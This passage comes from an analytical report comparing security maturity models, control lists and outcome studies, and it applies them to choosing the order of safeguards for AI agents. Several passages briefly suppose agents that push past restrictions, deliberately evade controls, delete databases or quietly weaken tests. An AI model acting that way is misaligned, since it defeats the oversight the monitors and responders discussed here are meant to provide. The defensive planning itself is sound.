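The Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM) began as an attempt to replace expert opinion with observation. Redmond Channel Partner (2009) reported that its creators picked nine companies from 35 that they considered to have the most successful software security programmes in the world, and interviewed the people in charge. According to the *BSIMM14 Report* (2023) from Black Duck, the security company that now runs the survey, the researchers then identified 110 activities, recorded which of them each company carried out, and asked the companies to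 check the results. By 2023 they had assessed 273 firms, and the model had grown to 126 activities in 12 practices.

Assessors interview people in person where they can. A firm's score is the number of activities it performs, with no partial credit. Black Duck advises companies that score themselves to look for evidence of enough depth and breadth before giving credit for an activity. An activity that covers half the company can therefore count fully or not at all, depending on whether the assessor considers that enough.

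BSIMM also has three levels, but unlike SAMM's, they reflect how often assessors observe an activity within a practice. Level 1 holds the most common activities and level 3 the rarest. New activities start at level 3 because nobody has counted them yet. In 2023 Black Duck added one for protecting the tools that developers use to build software. It had zero observations, so a reader who treated the levels as an order of adoption would have left it until last.

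Activities also move between levels as they become more or less common. In 2023, emergency response (the ability to change code or settings quickly during an attack) was a level 2 activity, found in 92 of 130 firms (71%). The scorecard in the next edition of Black Duck's *Building Security in Maturity Model (BSIMM)* no longer lists it at level 2, but has a new level 1 activity, found in 88 of 121 firms (73%). This is almost certainly the same activity with a new label. Its value and prerequisites need not have changed for it to move.

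BSIMM16, the latest edition, covers 111 organisations with about 223,700 developers and 91,200 applications (Black Duck, 2026). It reports that, for the first time in the survey's history, AI reshaped security priorities more than any other force. The use of attack intelligence to track new AI vulnerabilities rose by 10%, as did the use of custom rules that help automated code review catch flaws peculiar to AI-written code. The use of risk rankings to decide where AI-written code is safe to deploy rose by 12%.

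These percentages are easy to misread. For the previous edition, Black Duck reported that the use of adversarial tests had more than doubled, and the scorecards show a rise from 3 of 130 firms to 6 of 121. In that edition, 24 of the 121 firms used custom code review rules. If Black Duck calculated the new figure in the same way, a 10% rise means that about 24 of 111 firms now use them, the same number as before in a smaller sample.

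BSIMM16's AI findings mostly concern AI-written code rather than agents that act by themselves. It is the first edition to leave the framework's structure unchanged. Black Duck takes this as a sign that the field has matured, but it also means that a company looking for advice on agent monitors has to rely on activities that predate them.

### Why a common activity may be a bad first step

Black Duck is inconsistent about how closely companies should follow common practice. In an article on the new edition, it says BSIMM isn't a roadmap or a checklist, but then recommends it as a guide to what is "proven to work". The survey can't show what works, because it records firms' activities and not their breaches. For example, the 2023 report found that firms with security champions (developers with extra security training) scored 25% higher than firms without them. The higher score means those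 firms carry out more activities, but it doesn't show whether they are breached less often.

Activities can become common for reasons unrelated to their effectiveness. Black Duck attributes much of the recent growth in software bills of materials, which list a program's components, to government rules. Activities can also become less common because they cost too much. In 2023, the number of firms with an inventory of their running software fell by nine, which Black Duck links to tighter budgets and a move away from manual work. An inventory is a sensible early step, but only 53 of 130 firms still had one.

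The frequency of practices is also a poor guide to the order in which firms adopt them. An early InformIT article noted that all 30 firms then in the survey had basic host and network security, and concluded that they had put this in place before starting on software security. That may be true, but the count would be the same if they had started with software security.

The totals also don't show which activities occur together. In the BSIMM15 scorecard, 111 of 121 firms have incident response and 17 monitor how their applications behave. Most of the 17 probably do both, but they could include all ten firms that have no incident response. Black Duck could use its own records to publish how often activities occur together and, for firms it has assessed more than once, which came first.

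Monitoring may work well at those firms, but most of them probably added it to a response team they already had. Their experience is therefore weak evidence of what will happen at a company that copies only the monitoring and has no such team.

Firms commonly adopt security checkpoints without enforcing them, and this partial adoption may be reasonable. In 2023, 118 of 130 firms had points in development at which they checked a project's security, but only 71 enforced the result. At least 47 firms therefore let projects go ahead after failing a checkpoint. Black Duck recommends starting this way, so that teams learn how to pass before failure has consequences. This resembles shadow mode, in which a safeguard records what it would have done without acting on it. It is a good way to introduce a checkpoint as long as everyone knows that it does not yet block releases. If managers believe that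 it blocks unsafe ones, they may drop other checks.

Black Duck's advice for new programmes departs from the frequency order. It starts with a dedicated security group, followed by a published process, an inventory, basic infrastructure security, finding defects, and then managing them. The plan includes some activities that few firms perform, such as automated tests triggered by code changes (6 of 130 firms), because Black Duck considers them foundational. Black Duck also says that many of the steps will overlap. This matters most for the last two, because finding defects does little good if nobody fixes them, as with alerts that nobody reads.

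### A monitor on half the agents and nobody on call

A company might install a monitor on half its agents but have nobody to answer the alerts. If harm is spread evenly across the agents, this is the first step of the monitor-first order in the earlier example, which raised risk from 100 to 130.

Under CMMI, the closest area is incident resolution and prevention, which begins with recording incidents and resolving them. The company fails at that first hurdle. On the continuous route it gets a low rating for this area and may do better elsewhere. On the staged route, wherever the area is required, the failure holds down the rating of the whole organisation. Either way, an appraiser would tell the company to set up incident handling. (A company does choose which part of itself to put forward for appraisal, so it could leave out the unmonitored half.)

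Under SAMM, the monitor earns 0.5 for level 1 detection if the company meets the quality criteria. It earns nothing at level 2, because alerts have no escalation path, and the response stream scores 0. The incident management score is the average of the two streams, 0.25. Extending the monitor to every agent would add 0.25, and assigning people to respond would add 0.5. The company may still be more tempted to extend the monitor, because that could take one change to a configuration file, while responders need salaries.

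Under BSIMM, the company scores 1 or 0 for monitoring application behaviour, depending on whether half counts as enough, and 0 for incident response. A comparison with other firms would make the lack of incident response obvious, because 92% of them have it and only 14% have this kind of monitoring. The comparison would therefore also suggest adding responders, though only because most other firms have them.

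The table compares five states using the invented numbers from the earlier example, including the assumption that agents are used more widely whenever a monitor is running. The SAMM column counts only level 1 activities, and the BSIMM column counts the two activities just mentioned.

| State | CMMI incident area | SAMM score | BSIMM count | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor, nobody on call | Not met | 0 | 0 | 100 |
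| Monitor on half, nobody on call | Not met | 0.25 | 0 or 1 | 130 |
| Monitor on all, nobody on call | Not met | 0.5 | 1 | 130 |
| No monitor, responders on call | Met | 0.5 | 1 | 100 |
| Monitor on half, responders on call | Met | 0.75 | 1 or 2 | 89.1 |

SAMM and BSIMM give the third and fourth states identical scores, though risk is 30 points higher in the third. SAMM averages detection and response and BSIMM counts them, so in both models a company can offset a lack of one with more of the other, which the risk formula doesn't allow. CMMI's all-or-nothing rule is closer to the formula because the monitor earns no credit until somebody can act on it. But the rule rates the first three states the same, so it doesn't reflect the rise in risk from 100 to 130.

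Black Duck's description of input monitoring acknowledges the dependency, warning that log files are useful only if people or bots review them and take action. However, none of the three scores includes exposure, so none can show that a partial state is worse than the one before. The SAMM score would reflect the addition of many unmonitored agents, because the covered share would fall, but it wouldn't change if managers gave the existing agents access to the customer database.

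A company that already uses SAMM could fix part of this by reporting the lower of the two stream scores instead of their average. The second and third states would then score 0, and the score would not rise until the company put someone on call. To catch the increase in risk, the company would also have to record at each assessment what its agents can reach, and hold that access steady until the response score is above zero.

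## Threat data and expert ranking: security control lists that say what comes first

Maturity models mostly cover practices, such as having a process for detecting incidents, and leave the choice of technical measures to the company. Security teams also use control lists, which name specific measures and sometimes rank them. Three of the best known are the CIS Controls, Australia's Essential Eight, and the PCI DSS Prioritized Approach for companies that handle payment cards. Their designers could draw on records of many years of breaches by human attackers. Nobody has comparable records for AI agents, so a company that runs agents can learn more from the reasoning behind each ranking than from the ranking itself.

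### CIS Controls: the cheapest and most basic measures

The Center for Internet Security (CIS), a US nonprofit, publishes 18 controls that contain 153 safeguards. CIS divides the safeguards into three Implementation Groups and advises every organisation to start with Group 1, which it calls "essential cyber hygiene". Group 1 has 56 safeguards and typically suits a small or medium-sized organisation with little security expertise. Group 2 adds 74, for organisations with more resources and more at risk. Group 3 adds the last 23, for those that employ security specialists and need to withstand sophisticated attacks.

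The people who maintain the controls sorted them by "difficulty and cost to implement", according to a CIS report that Inside Cybersecurity quotes. MS-ISAC's *Establishing Essential Cyber Hygiene* (2023) likewise describes Group 1 as the least costly and difficult. It adds that the group helps against general, non-targeted attacks but isn't a "silver bullet". Starting with cheap measures makes sense for a company that might stop early, since it can install more of them before the money runs out, but a measure's price doesn't show how much it helps.

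The list starts with an inventory of devices, followed by one of software. Neither inventory blocks an attack, but they come first because a company can't update a laptop or remove a program it doesn't know it has.

CIS later checked its groups against threat data in the Community Defense Model. The model uses ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques run by the nonprofit MITRE. As CIS describes the method, its analysts identified the five most important types of attack from Verizon's annual report on data breaches. They listed the ATT&CK techniques that make up each type, then matched those techniques to the safeguards that can mitigate or detect them.

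CIS reports that Group 1 covers 77% of the techniques used across the five types of attack, and that the full set of safeguards covers 91%. In the breakdown by type (CIS, 2021), Group 1's coverage ranges from 77% for malware to 86% for web application hacking and for misuse by insiders. The full set covers about 86% of all the techniques in ATT&CK, which is lower than 91% because ATT&CK includes techniques that the five types of attack don't use.

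Group 1 contains 37% of the safeguards and provides 77% coverage, while the other 97 safeguards add only 14 percentage points. But if a technique counts as covered once a single safeguard matches it, diminishing returns are built into the count, because a second safeguard against the same technique adds nothing even if the first one often fails. The count also doesn't show which measures work better together, such as a monitor and the people who respond to it.

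### Why covered techniques aren't stopped attacks

An attack is a chain of techniques, so the share of techniques that safeguards cover can differ greatly from the share of attacks they stop. Suppose an attack has five stages, with four possible techniques at each, or 20 in all. Blocking three of the four at every stage covers 75% of the techniques, but an attacker who uses the remaining technique at each stage still gets through. Blocking all four at a single stage stops every attack, although it covers only 20% of the techniques.

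The count also doesn't account for how often attackers use each technique, how much damage it does, or whether the company has installed the safeguard everywhere. Group 1 covers 83% of the techniques used in targeted intrusions and 77% of those used in malware, although its stated purpose is to defend against non-targeted attacks. This is probably because skilled attackers use many of the same techniques as other attackers but execute them better, a difference the count doesn't measure.

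The percentages also depend on how analysts map controls to attack techniques. In the first version of the model, which Inside Cybersecurity reported on, Group 1 covered 100% of the insider techniques. The figure fell to 86% in version 2, but that version used a more detailed mapping and a newer edition of the controls, so the drop does not show that insiders had become harder to stop.

Inventories rank low when safeguards are ordered by the number of attack techniques they cover. Help Net Security's *Cyber defense* notes that ATT&CK may not list inventories as defensive measures at all, though other safeguards need them. A process for keeping systems securely configured stands out in the model, and CIS calls it a "linchpin" for all five types of attack. A company that ranked safeguards only by this number would therefore start with configuration and might never make an inventory. CIS avoids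 this by letting its experts' judgement about prerequisites override the ranking.

### The Essential Eight: the same level everywhere

The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the national signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency, chose eight strategies it considered the most effective. It advises organisations to update applications, update operating systems, require a second proof of identity at login (multi-factor authentication), restrict administrator accounts, allow only approved programs to run (application control), restrict Microsoft Office macros, turn off risky features in browsers and similar software, and keep backups.

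ASD's *Essential Eight maturity model* (2017), last updated in November 2023, defines its levels by the attackers they are meant to stop. Level One is for attackers who use widely available tools and look for any victim with a common weakness. Level Zero means an organisation has weaknesses these attackers could exploit. Level Two is for attackers who invest more time in a target and phish for passwords, and Level Three is for those who adapt to a particular target and rely much less on public tools. ASD warns that even Level Three won't stop someone who invests enough time, money and effort.

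Level One already requires automated discovery of devices at least once a fortnight, as part of keeping software up to date. ASD therefore introduces the inventory together with a measure that uses it, so a company doesn't spend months listing devices before it gets any protection. Level One also requires tested backups, but not monitoring of event logs.

ASD advises organisations to reach the same level in all eight strategies before raising any of them further, because the strategies complement each other and cover different threats. VMIA, the Victorian government's insurer, describes this as implementing them "as a package". Epic IT, which sells help with compliance, says in *The Essential 8 Compliance Guide for Australian Businesses (2026)* that an organisation's lowest score sets its overall level. Its reason is that attackers target the weakest point.

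This weakest-link argument is least convincing for Level One attackers. Suppose 100 of them attack a company in a year, 25 by each of four methods, and none tries a second method. Blocking one method stops 25 attacks and blocking three stops 75, so each step helps even if the company never blocks all four. A persistent attacker who tries all four methods will still get in if only three are blocked. Equally strong protection against every method therefore matters more at Level Three than at Level One, where most organisations start.

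The argument also depends on the strategies guarding alternative ways in. Some do, since an attacker can exploit an outdated online service or log in with a stolen password. But restricted administrator accounts and backups limit the damage once an attacker is inside. If half of all attacks get in and half of those cause serious damage, 25% of all attacks do. Halving either share reduces that to 12.5%, so there is no need to strengthen both at the same rate.

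Requiring even strength can also delay more useful controls. Epic IT finds that updates and multi-factor authentication are usually the fastest to put in place, while application control takes longer. Login codes that an attacker can phish meet Level One but not Level Two. Under ASD's rule, a small firm whose main problem is phishing should finish application control at Level One before it moves to phishing-resistant logins. It would probably be safer doing the logins first. Cornelius Mare of Fortinet made a broader complaint in Information Age (2026), calling the Essential Eight "poor ROI" against current threats. Fortinet sells other security products, so it isn't neutral.

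ASD does allow exceptions. An organisation can document a gap, add a compensating control and still qualify for the level. This makes the rule more affordable, but the overall level then reveals less about which protections are in place. (Audits of agencies' own assessments, which come later, show how far a claimed level can differ from the real one.)

### The 2026 replacement

ASD made no structural changes to the Essential Eight in 2025, but in June 2026 it announced that it would replace the framework. One reason was a long-standing complaint that organisations seemed to be getting worse even though their security hadn't changed. Chris Horlyck, an ASD official, confirmed the problem in iTnews' *ASD to retire Essential Eight cyber security framework within next two years*. ASD had been adding defences against new attack methods to the existing levels, so organisations had to do more to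 keep the same rating.

The government's own figures show this effect. IDM's *ASD Flags Next Generation of Essential Eight* (2026) reports that 25% of federal entities reached Level Two overall in 2023, 15% in 2024 and 22% in 2025. ASD attributes the shortfall to the stricter requirements it introduced in November 2023, which included a greater focus on urgent updates because ASD (2023) had assessed how quickly attackers exploit new flaws. The same defences provide less protection if attackers get faster, so a lower rating isn't necessarily wrong, but it can't show whether the organisation or its attackers changed.

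On 15 October 2026 ASD launched the replacement, ASD Essentials, with chapters on enterprise IT, cloud services, and operational technology (the systems that run industrial equipment). ASD will maintain both frameworks during the transition, and organisations must still meet their existing obligations. According to Information Age's *ASD overhauls Essential Eight with new cyber framework* (2026), the new framework's principles set out the outcomes to achieve, its actions achieve those outcomes, and its domains group assets and business functions of similar risk.

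Epic IT says the framework has no overall levels. "Priority phases" set the order of work, and assessors rate how effective each action is in each domain. An organisation can therefore put its most important systems first, and a weak result in one domain no longer hides a strong one elsewhere. But these ratings depend more on judgement. Prins Ralston of the Australian Computer Society told Information Age that it is better to ask whether security works than whether someone ticked a box, but that someone has to answer that question.

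ASD Essentials has no chapter on AI agents so far, though Horlyck said in June that one was possible. ASD lists a separate publication on AI considerations. Its other AI guidance from 2026 covers sandboxes, minimal permissions, audit trails and human approval for high-impact actions, according to Epic IT's *ASD's new AI guidance is your first look*.

### PCI DSS: less to steal

PCI DSS is the payment card industry's security standard. It is long enough that companies may not know where to begin, so the council that maintains it also publishes Prioritized Approach. PCI SSC's *How does the Prioritized Approach work?* describes it as a way for companies that don't yet comply to find the quickest path to lower risk. It sorts all the requirements into six milestones:

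1. Stop storing sensitive authentication data, such as card security codes, and limit how long other card data is kept.
2. Protect systems and networks, and prepare to respond to a breach.
3. Secure the applications that handle payments.
4. Monitor and control access to systems.
5. Protect the card data that the company still needs to store.
6. Complete the remaining requirements.

According to Salisbury's *Prioritized Approach to PCI*, the order of the milestones draws on breach data and feedback from assessors. Milestone 1 reduces what a thief can take, even if every other protection fails, but it doesn't make a break-in less likely. In the risk formula, it lowers exposure, as permission limits do for agents.

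The council also puts preparation for a breach two milestones before monitoring. This matches the best order in the earlier example with invented numbers: limits, then responders, then the monitor. The match is encouraging but doesn't prove the order is right, because nobody appears to have compared merchants that followed the milestones with merchants that used another order.

PCI SSC warns that no single milestone provides comprehensive security or compliance. A merchant that has completed four milestones has probably reduced its risk a good deal, but it still doesn't comply with the standard. Separating progress from compliance is sensible because it lets the merchant show its managers what it has achieved without suggesting to its bank or customers that the work is finished. SAMM's partial credit doesn't make this distinction, because an unfinished programme and a finished one differ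 only in their scores.

### Four rules for the same seven safeguards

The software company with seven safeguards to install would start in different places depending on which rule it borrowed.

| Rule | Where it appears | First step for AI agents | What the company needs to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prerequisites first | CIS inventories | List the agents, then log their actions | Which safeguards depend on others |
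| Most common attacks first | Community Defense Model, Essential Eight levels | Prevent the most frequent failures | How often each failure occurs |
| Even strength | Essential Eight | Bring every safeguard to a basic standard | How to compare the strength of different safeguards |
| Worst consequences first | PCI DSS Milestone 1 | Remove access that could lead to severe harm | What agents can reach and what can be undone |

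Ranking by frequency is the hardest rule to apply to agents. Suppose a company's agents break a test suite 200 times a year, at a cost of $500 each time, and delete an important database once every five years on average, at a cost of $5 million. The expected yearly losses are $100,000 from broken tests and $1 million from deletions. But if deletions occur at random, there is about an 82% chance of none in the first year and a 55% chance of none in the first three years. A company that ranked threats by its own records would probably spend its money on the test suites.

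Pooling records would help, because a hundred similar companies would together see about 20 deletions a year, enough to show that the problem is real. CIS gets this kind of evidence about human attackers from Verizon's breach report. For agents, the public record consists largely of disclosures by a few AI companies, which can only disclose what they noticed. Agents also change quickly, so the failures that were common last year may not be common now.

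ASD defines levels by what an attacker can do, an approach that needs less data. A company could plan first for agents that make mistakes, then for agents that push past restrictions to finish a task, and finally for agents that deliberately evade controls. It would still have to judge which of these it faces, and one agent might do all three.

The company can put prerequisites first without any incident history, but finishing all of them before starting the safeguards that use them would leave risk unchanged for months. ASD's treatment of device discovery suggests a better plan. In the first quarter, the company could list only the agents that can reach live systems and restrict them straight away. The rest of the inventory can wait until another safeguard needs it.

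Putting the worst consequences first also works without a long record of incidents, since engineers can find out what an agent can reach and whether the company could undo the damage. They could easily miss something, though, because an agent might damage code, customer records, or a system nobody thought to protect, whereas merchants know that thieves want card data. An agent may also need some dangerous access to do its job. A company can stop storing card security codes, but it can't take email away from an agent whose job is to write to customers. When access has to remain, requiring a person's approval before irreversible actions is a reasonable substitute for removing it.

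Aiming for equal strength is less useful across the seven safeguards, because there is no obvious way to compare the strength of a sandbox with that of a response team. It makes more sense for alternative routes to the same serious harm, where the least protected route matters most. If an agent could delete the customer database through a command line, an administrator's web page or a backup tool, the company should restrict all three before it spends more on any one of them.

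## Field data: whether higher maturity levels go with fewer defects and breaches

Maturity models and ranked control lists would be more convincing if organisations that got further through them suffered less harm. To test this, researchers studying process models such as CMMI mostly count software defects, and those studying security measures count breaches or insurance claims. Defects are much easier to study, because a large project produces thousands of them, while breaches are rare and victims may hide them or never notice them.

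### Defects at one company over twenty years

In *Effects of Process Maturity on Quality, Cycle Time, and Effort*, Harter, Krishnan and Slaughter (2000) compared 30 software products from one major IT firm. Products built at higher levels of the Capability Maturity Model, CMMI's predecessor, had better quality. The processes took extra effort, but the better quality saved more, so development took less time and work overall. A company partway through adoption might not see this benefit if the new processes add work months before repairs decline.

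A misspelled label and a crash each add one to a count of defects, just as a test run and a deleted database each add one to a count of monitored actions. Hewlett-Packard set out to cut its defects tenfold in five years. After nine years it had cut defect density by a factor of six, but critical and serious errors by a factor of only 2.5. *Does Software Process Improvement Reduce the Severity of Defects?* (Harter, Kemerer and Slaughter, 2011) cites this case as part of the limited earlier evidence on severity.

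Their own study covers 20 years of work on one inventory management system of 7.7 million lines of code. The developer rose from level 1 to level 5 in that time. They analysed 7,545 defects. Testers found 6,190 of them before the customer accepted the software, and users found the other 1,355 afterwards. About 58% of the defects found by testers and 61% of those found by users were severe, meaning the software crashed or failed at something the business needed. The developer and the customer checked each other's severity ratings, which is unusual in this field.

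Harter and colleagues then estimated how the chance that a defect was severe changed with the maturity level, after allowing for each project's size, complexity and vagueness of requirements. For an average project, being one level higher was associated with a chance about 2.7 percentage points lower before release and 14 points lower after it. Before release, the benefit was concentrated in difficult projects. Among more complex projects, the share of defects that were severe was 66% at level 1 and 45% at level 5, while among simpler ones it was 61% and 60%. Vague requirements removed most of the benefit before release, since a disciplined process helps little when it is unclear what the software should do.

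The study measures the share of defects that are severe, which can fall even when the number of severe defects rises. For example, a project that goes from 60 severe defects out of 100 to 90 out of 200 lowers its share from 60% to 45%. That probably didn't happen here, because earlier research found that total defects also fall as maturity rises.

A bigger worry is that the company's level mostly rose over time and the equations have no term for the year, so better testing tools or anything else that improved over the two decades could explain part of the fall. Harter and colleagues did check team experience, turnover and size, and none made a significant difference. The company also dropped from level 3 to level 2 in the thirteenth year, before recovering the next year. They report that the severe share was higher when the level was lower, which steady progress in tools wouldn't explain,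 but this is only one drop at one company.

The two studies may not be independent. A conference paper by Harter and Slaughter used 12 years of data from the systems integration division of an IT company, and the 20-year study used data from the same kind of division. It seems likely that all of this work describes one site, which would make it a single successful case observed over many years.

Evidence from a different set of projects is weaker. *The Impact of Process Maturity on Defect Density* (Shah, Morisio and Torchiano, 2012) analysed 61 projects and found only a small, statistically insignificant difference in defect density between those that used CMMI and those that didn't. Projects at level 1 did have significantly higher defect density than projects at level 3. With 61 projects split into several groups, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit, and some of the projects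 without CMMI may have had good processes of their own.

### Results that companies chose to report

The Software Engineering Institute also collected results from 35 organisations that used CMMI. *Performance Results of CMMI-Based Process Improvement* (Gibson, Goldenson and Kost, 2006) reports median improvements of 48% in quality, 34% in cost and 61% in productivity, and a median return on investment of four to one.

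Each organisation chose its own measures and period, and most compared themselves with their own past performance. The improvements in quality range up to 132%. Defects can't fall by more than 100%, so the organisations can't all have been measuring the reduction in defects. Some also changed their staff or technology at the same time.

Only one of the 134 data points in the summary was negative, probably because, as Gibson and colleagues note, organisations rarely discuss their disappointments in public. Most of the figures also came from organisations at levels 4 and 5. A company that adopted half of level 2, got worse and gave up would probably not appear in the data. Gibson and colleagues call the results a proof of concept and not a guarantee, which seems right. Large improvements are possible, but a company can't use these data to estimate how likely it is to get one.

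Newer data are far more plentiful but have much the same problem. The CMMI Institute's *CMMI Technical Report* (2026) covers 24,246 appraisals from 2020 to 2025 and reports an average 22% fall in defect density. Organisations met 88% of the objectives they reported; the headline figure of 92% includes objectives they expected to meet soon. Trained appraisers check these results, so fabrication is less of a concern than selection bias. Organisations choose their own objectives, and one that has just had a bad year for defects is likely to choose reducing them and then to improve somewhat whatever it does. The institute also has an interest in favourable results because it sells the model.

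The appraisals provide even less evidence about half-finished programmes. In 2025, 75% were for level 3 and 24% for level 5, which leaves about 1% for levels 1, 2 and 4 combined.

No comparable outcome studies seem to exist for SAMM or BSIMM. The CMMI results are a poor substitute because software can do everything its customer asked for and still let an attacker in.

### Cyber Essentials on paper

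Cyber Essentials is a UK government scheme, launched in 2014, that certifies organisations for five basic controls: firewalls, secure configuration, restricted user accounts, malware protection, and prompt security updates. For the basic certificate, an organisation assesses itself and an outside body checks the answers. A higher certificate, Cyber Essentials Plus, adds independent tests.

*Basic Cyber Hygiene*, by Such, Ciholas and colleagues, examined how many known vulnerabilities these controls would mitigate. The researchers drew 200 at random from the 10,488 that a public database had listed over two years, then studied the systems of four small firms in finance, specialist science, web development and hotel services. Of the 200 vulnerabilities, 137 applied to at least one of the firms. The controls would fully mitigate 95 (69%), partly mitigate 40 (29%) and leave 2 unmitigated. In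 38 of the 40 partial cases, the firm's protection depended on a supplier releasing a fix.

Two researchers independently judged each case from network plans, settings and interviews, without attacking the firms' systems. They assumed that the firms would apply the controls almost perfectly, so the result applies to a finished programme. A firm that updates half its computers could get much less than half the benefit if an attacker can find the other half.

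Updates contributed to the most mitigations and restricted accounts to the fewest. This ranking isn't general advice on what to install first, because the study covered only remote attacks with widely available tools and left out phishing, malicious insiders and targeted attacks. Restricted accounts would probably rank higher against an insider, who is a closer comparison than a remote attacker for an AI agent that already has a login.

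Later government documents made the result sound stronger. The *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, cites a 2015 report by Such's team for the claim that the controls mitigated 99% of vulnerabilities. It then cites the later article as further evidence, though the report and the article appear to describe the same research. The 99% seems to combine fully and partly mitigated cases (135 out of 137).

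### Certified firms and their insurance claims

DSIT's evaluators surveyed 606 current and former certificate holders and 516 organisations that had never held a certificate. They considered following organisations from before certification to at least a year after it, which would have been much more informative, but comparing two groups was quicker. They didn't match the groups in detail. They recruited most of the holders by email through the bodies that had certified them, and most of the others by telephone. Only 6% of the organisations they called took part.

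The evaluators also didn't use attacks as an outcome, because attacks can be infrequent and organisations are reluctant to disclose them. Most of their findings are therefore opinions. For example, 82% of holders were confident that the controls had improved their protection against common threats. But organisations that had never held a certificate were similarly confident about their security, and DSIT suspects that many of them were overconfident.

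Firms with a certificate were more worried about falling victim to an attack (5.8 out of 10) than firms without one (3.7). This is some evidence against the idea that a certificate makes firms complacent, although worried firms may also be more likely to seek one.

Insurance claims are the closest thing to a measured outcome. DSIT quotes a finding, based on claims from 2022, that certified organisations made 80% fewer claims than uncertified ones with the same policy. The figure has since risen to 92%, and NCSC, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives its source as the provider of the free insurance that comes with certification. *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, a UK minister's speech, presented the 92% as proof that the scheme improves security. DSIT's *Summary of research on the economic impact of cyber attacks* (2025) repeats the number, but its footnote cites scheme statistics and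 an NCSC page instead of a study of claims.

Certified firms may differ from other firms in ways that also affect their claims, so "proof" is too strong a word. In DSIT's survey, 76% of certificate holders had taken precautions beyond the five controls. Suppose the five controls alone halve a firm's claims, and its other precautions and habits cut the remainder by 60%. An insurer would then see 80% fewer claims among such firms (0.5 × 0.4 = 20% of the original level), but a firm that adopted only the five controls would get a 50% reduction.

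The bundled policy is also a narrow source of data, because it is available only to organisations with a turnover below £20 million and pays up to £25,000. Some holders already had larger policies and might claim on those instead. *Mind the security gap* notes high-profile breaches at organisations that held a certificate at the time. The gap in claims is big enough that the controls probably help small firms, but a company shouldn't use the 80% or 92% figure in its own risk calculation.

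### Multi-factor authentication everywhere or only in places

Firms with a Cyber Essentials certificate are supposed to have all five controls, so no study of the certificates can show which control a company should install first. Insurance questionnaires are more useful for this because they cover each control separately. In *Using Data to Prioritize Cybersecurity Investments* (2023), the insurance broker Marsh McLennan linked its clients' answers to its records of cyber claims.

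The largest difference was for automated hardening, which applies secure settings to servers and operating systems. Firms that didn't use it were nearly six times as likely to have an incident as firms that did. The difference was surprisingly small for multi-factor authentication, which security teams often recommend first. Firms without it were only 1.4 times as likely to suffer a successful attack as firms that applied it broadly. Marsh McLennan concluded that multi-factor authentication works only when it protects all critical data, remote logins and administrator accounts.

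The weakest-link rule would predict this, since a persistent attacker with a stolen password needs only one login that doesn't require a second proof of identity.

However, a firm that applies multi-factor authentication everywhere is probably well organised in other ways. It needs something like an inventory of its logins, and it has to overrule departments that want an exception. Some of the advantage of complete coverage may come from these habits. The finding supports closing the last gap in coverage before moving on to another measure, but it doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from closing that gap.

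Marsh McLennan sells insurance and security advice, so it gains when clients take controls seriously. Its clients' answers and claims are private, so outsiders can't easily check the analysis. Firms also have a reason to exaggerate when they describe their security to an insurance broker. If some of the firms that reported complete coverage had gaps, the true benefit of complete coverage is larger than the 1.4 figure. The British claims figures are newer, but they also come from an insurance provider and can't show the effect of each control separately.

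### Why better-protected firms can look less safe

Differences between firms can also make a good control look harmful. Daniel Woods and Rainer Böhme reviewed research that measures cyber risk in *SoK: Quantifying Cyber Risk* (2021). They explain that firms with more controls can appear to have more incidents because larger and more attractive targets buy more security and also detect more of the incidents they suffer.

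In an invented group of 500 firms, 100 are large and 400 are small. Without network monitoring, 40% of the large firms and 5% of the small ones would have a serious incident each year. Monitoring halves both rates. Most of the large firms have bought it, and most of the small ones haven't.

| Firms with an incident | With monitoring | Without monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Large firms | 16 of 80 (20%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
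| Small firms | 2 of 80 (2.5%) | 16 of 320 (5%) |
| All firms | 18 of 160 (11.3%) | 24 of 340 (7.1%) |

Monitoring halves the risk for every firm that has it, but the bottom row shows about 60% more incidents among firms with monitoring. This is because large firms have more incidents, and half of the monitored firms are large, compared with 6% of the others. Comparing firms within the same size group gives the true effect.

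Differences in detection are harder to correct for than differences in firm size. If firms with monitoring notice 90% of their incidents and firms without it notice 50%, the recorded rates become 10.1% and 3.5%, so firms with monitoring look nearly three times as likely to have an incident. Comparing firms of the same size no longer solves the problem. Among large firms, 18% of those with monitoring and 20% of those without it record an incident, so a control that halves risk seems to cut it by only a tenth.

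Researchers can often find out how large a firm is, but not how many incidents it missed. They can get around this by counting only harms that are obvious without a monitor, such as a day when the whole business stopped. This works better for ransomware, whose victims know they were attacked, than for an AI agent that copies a file or weakens a test without anyone noticing.

Careful firms make the five Cyber Essentials controls look more effective than they are, while large targets and better detection make monitoring look less effective. A study that can't measure these distortions may be wrong in either direction by an unknown amount, and a larger sample doesn't correct the error.

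### Organisations that are halfway through

The most useful evidence for choosing an order of adoption would show what happened to similar organisations after each step, but almost none of these studies follow one organisation through successive partial states. The 20-year study of severe defects comes closest, but it treats maturity as a single number. A product that spent half its development at level 2 and half at level 3 counts as 2.5, and the equations fit a constant effect per level for any given kind of project. If adopting part of a level had made things worse for a year, the estimate would have averaged that year into the overall improvement.

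Two of the companies in Gibson and colleagues' collection reported results for more than one stage. At DB Systems, a German IT provider, costs fell by 20% on the way to level 2 and by a further 32% of the original costs as it approached level 3. The company would therefore have been better off even if it had stopped at level 2.

The Scottish division of NCR had a rougher transition. Before it moved to CMMI, it was already at level 3 of the older model, and its projects missed their planned dates by a little over 60 days on average. That gap widened as soon as the move began. It apparently reached about 130 days, then fell below 20 within a year of the division reaching CMMI level 2. If NCR had stopped at the worst point, its projects would have been about twice as far off schedule as before the move. These figures are for delays rather than breaches, but they show that a before-and-after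 comparison can miss a period of worse performance in between.

A similar bad period in security would be very hard to detect. Suppose 5% of firms have a breach each year, and a badly chosen first step raises this to 6.5%, the same 30% increase as in the earlier monitor-first example. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level, researchers would need about 3,800 firms that had taken the step and 3,800 similar firms that hadn't. No existing group of companies with AI agents is likely to have shared records from that many firms.

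Cyber Essentials is large enough to study how firms' claims change as they add controls. According to DSIT, the scheme issued 38,591 basic certificates in the year to June 2025, and each one lasts a year, so many organisations return. If applicants recorded which of the five controls they had before they began and the date they added each of the others, an insurer could match those dates to claims. Researchers could then compare each firm with itself at different stages, which removes the differences between large and small firms that distort the existing figures. They would also need to ask why a firm added a control when it did, because many firms buy security just after an attack, and the following year would probably have been quieter anyway.

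## Audits and breach investigations: safeguards that existed on paper

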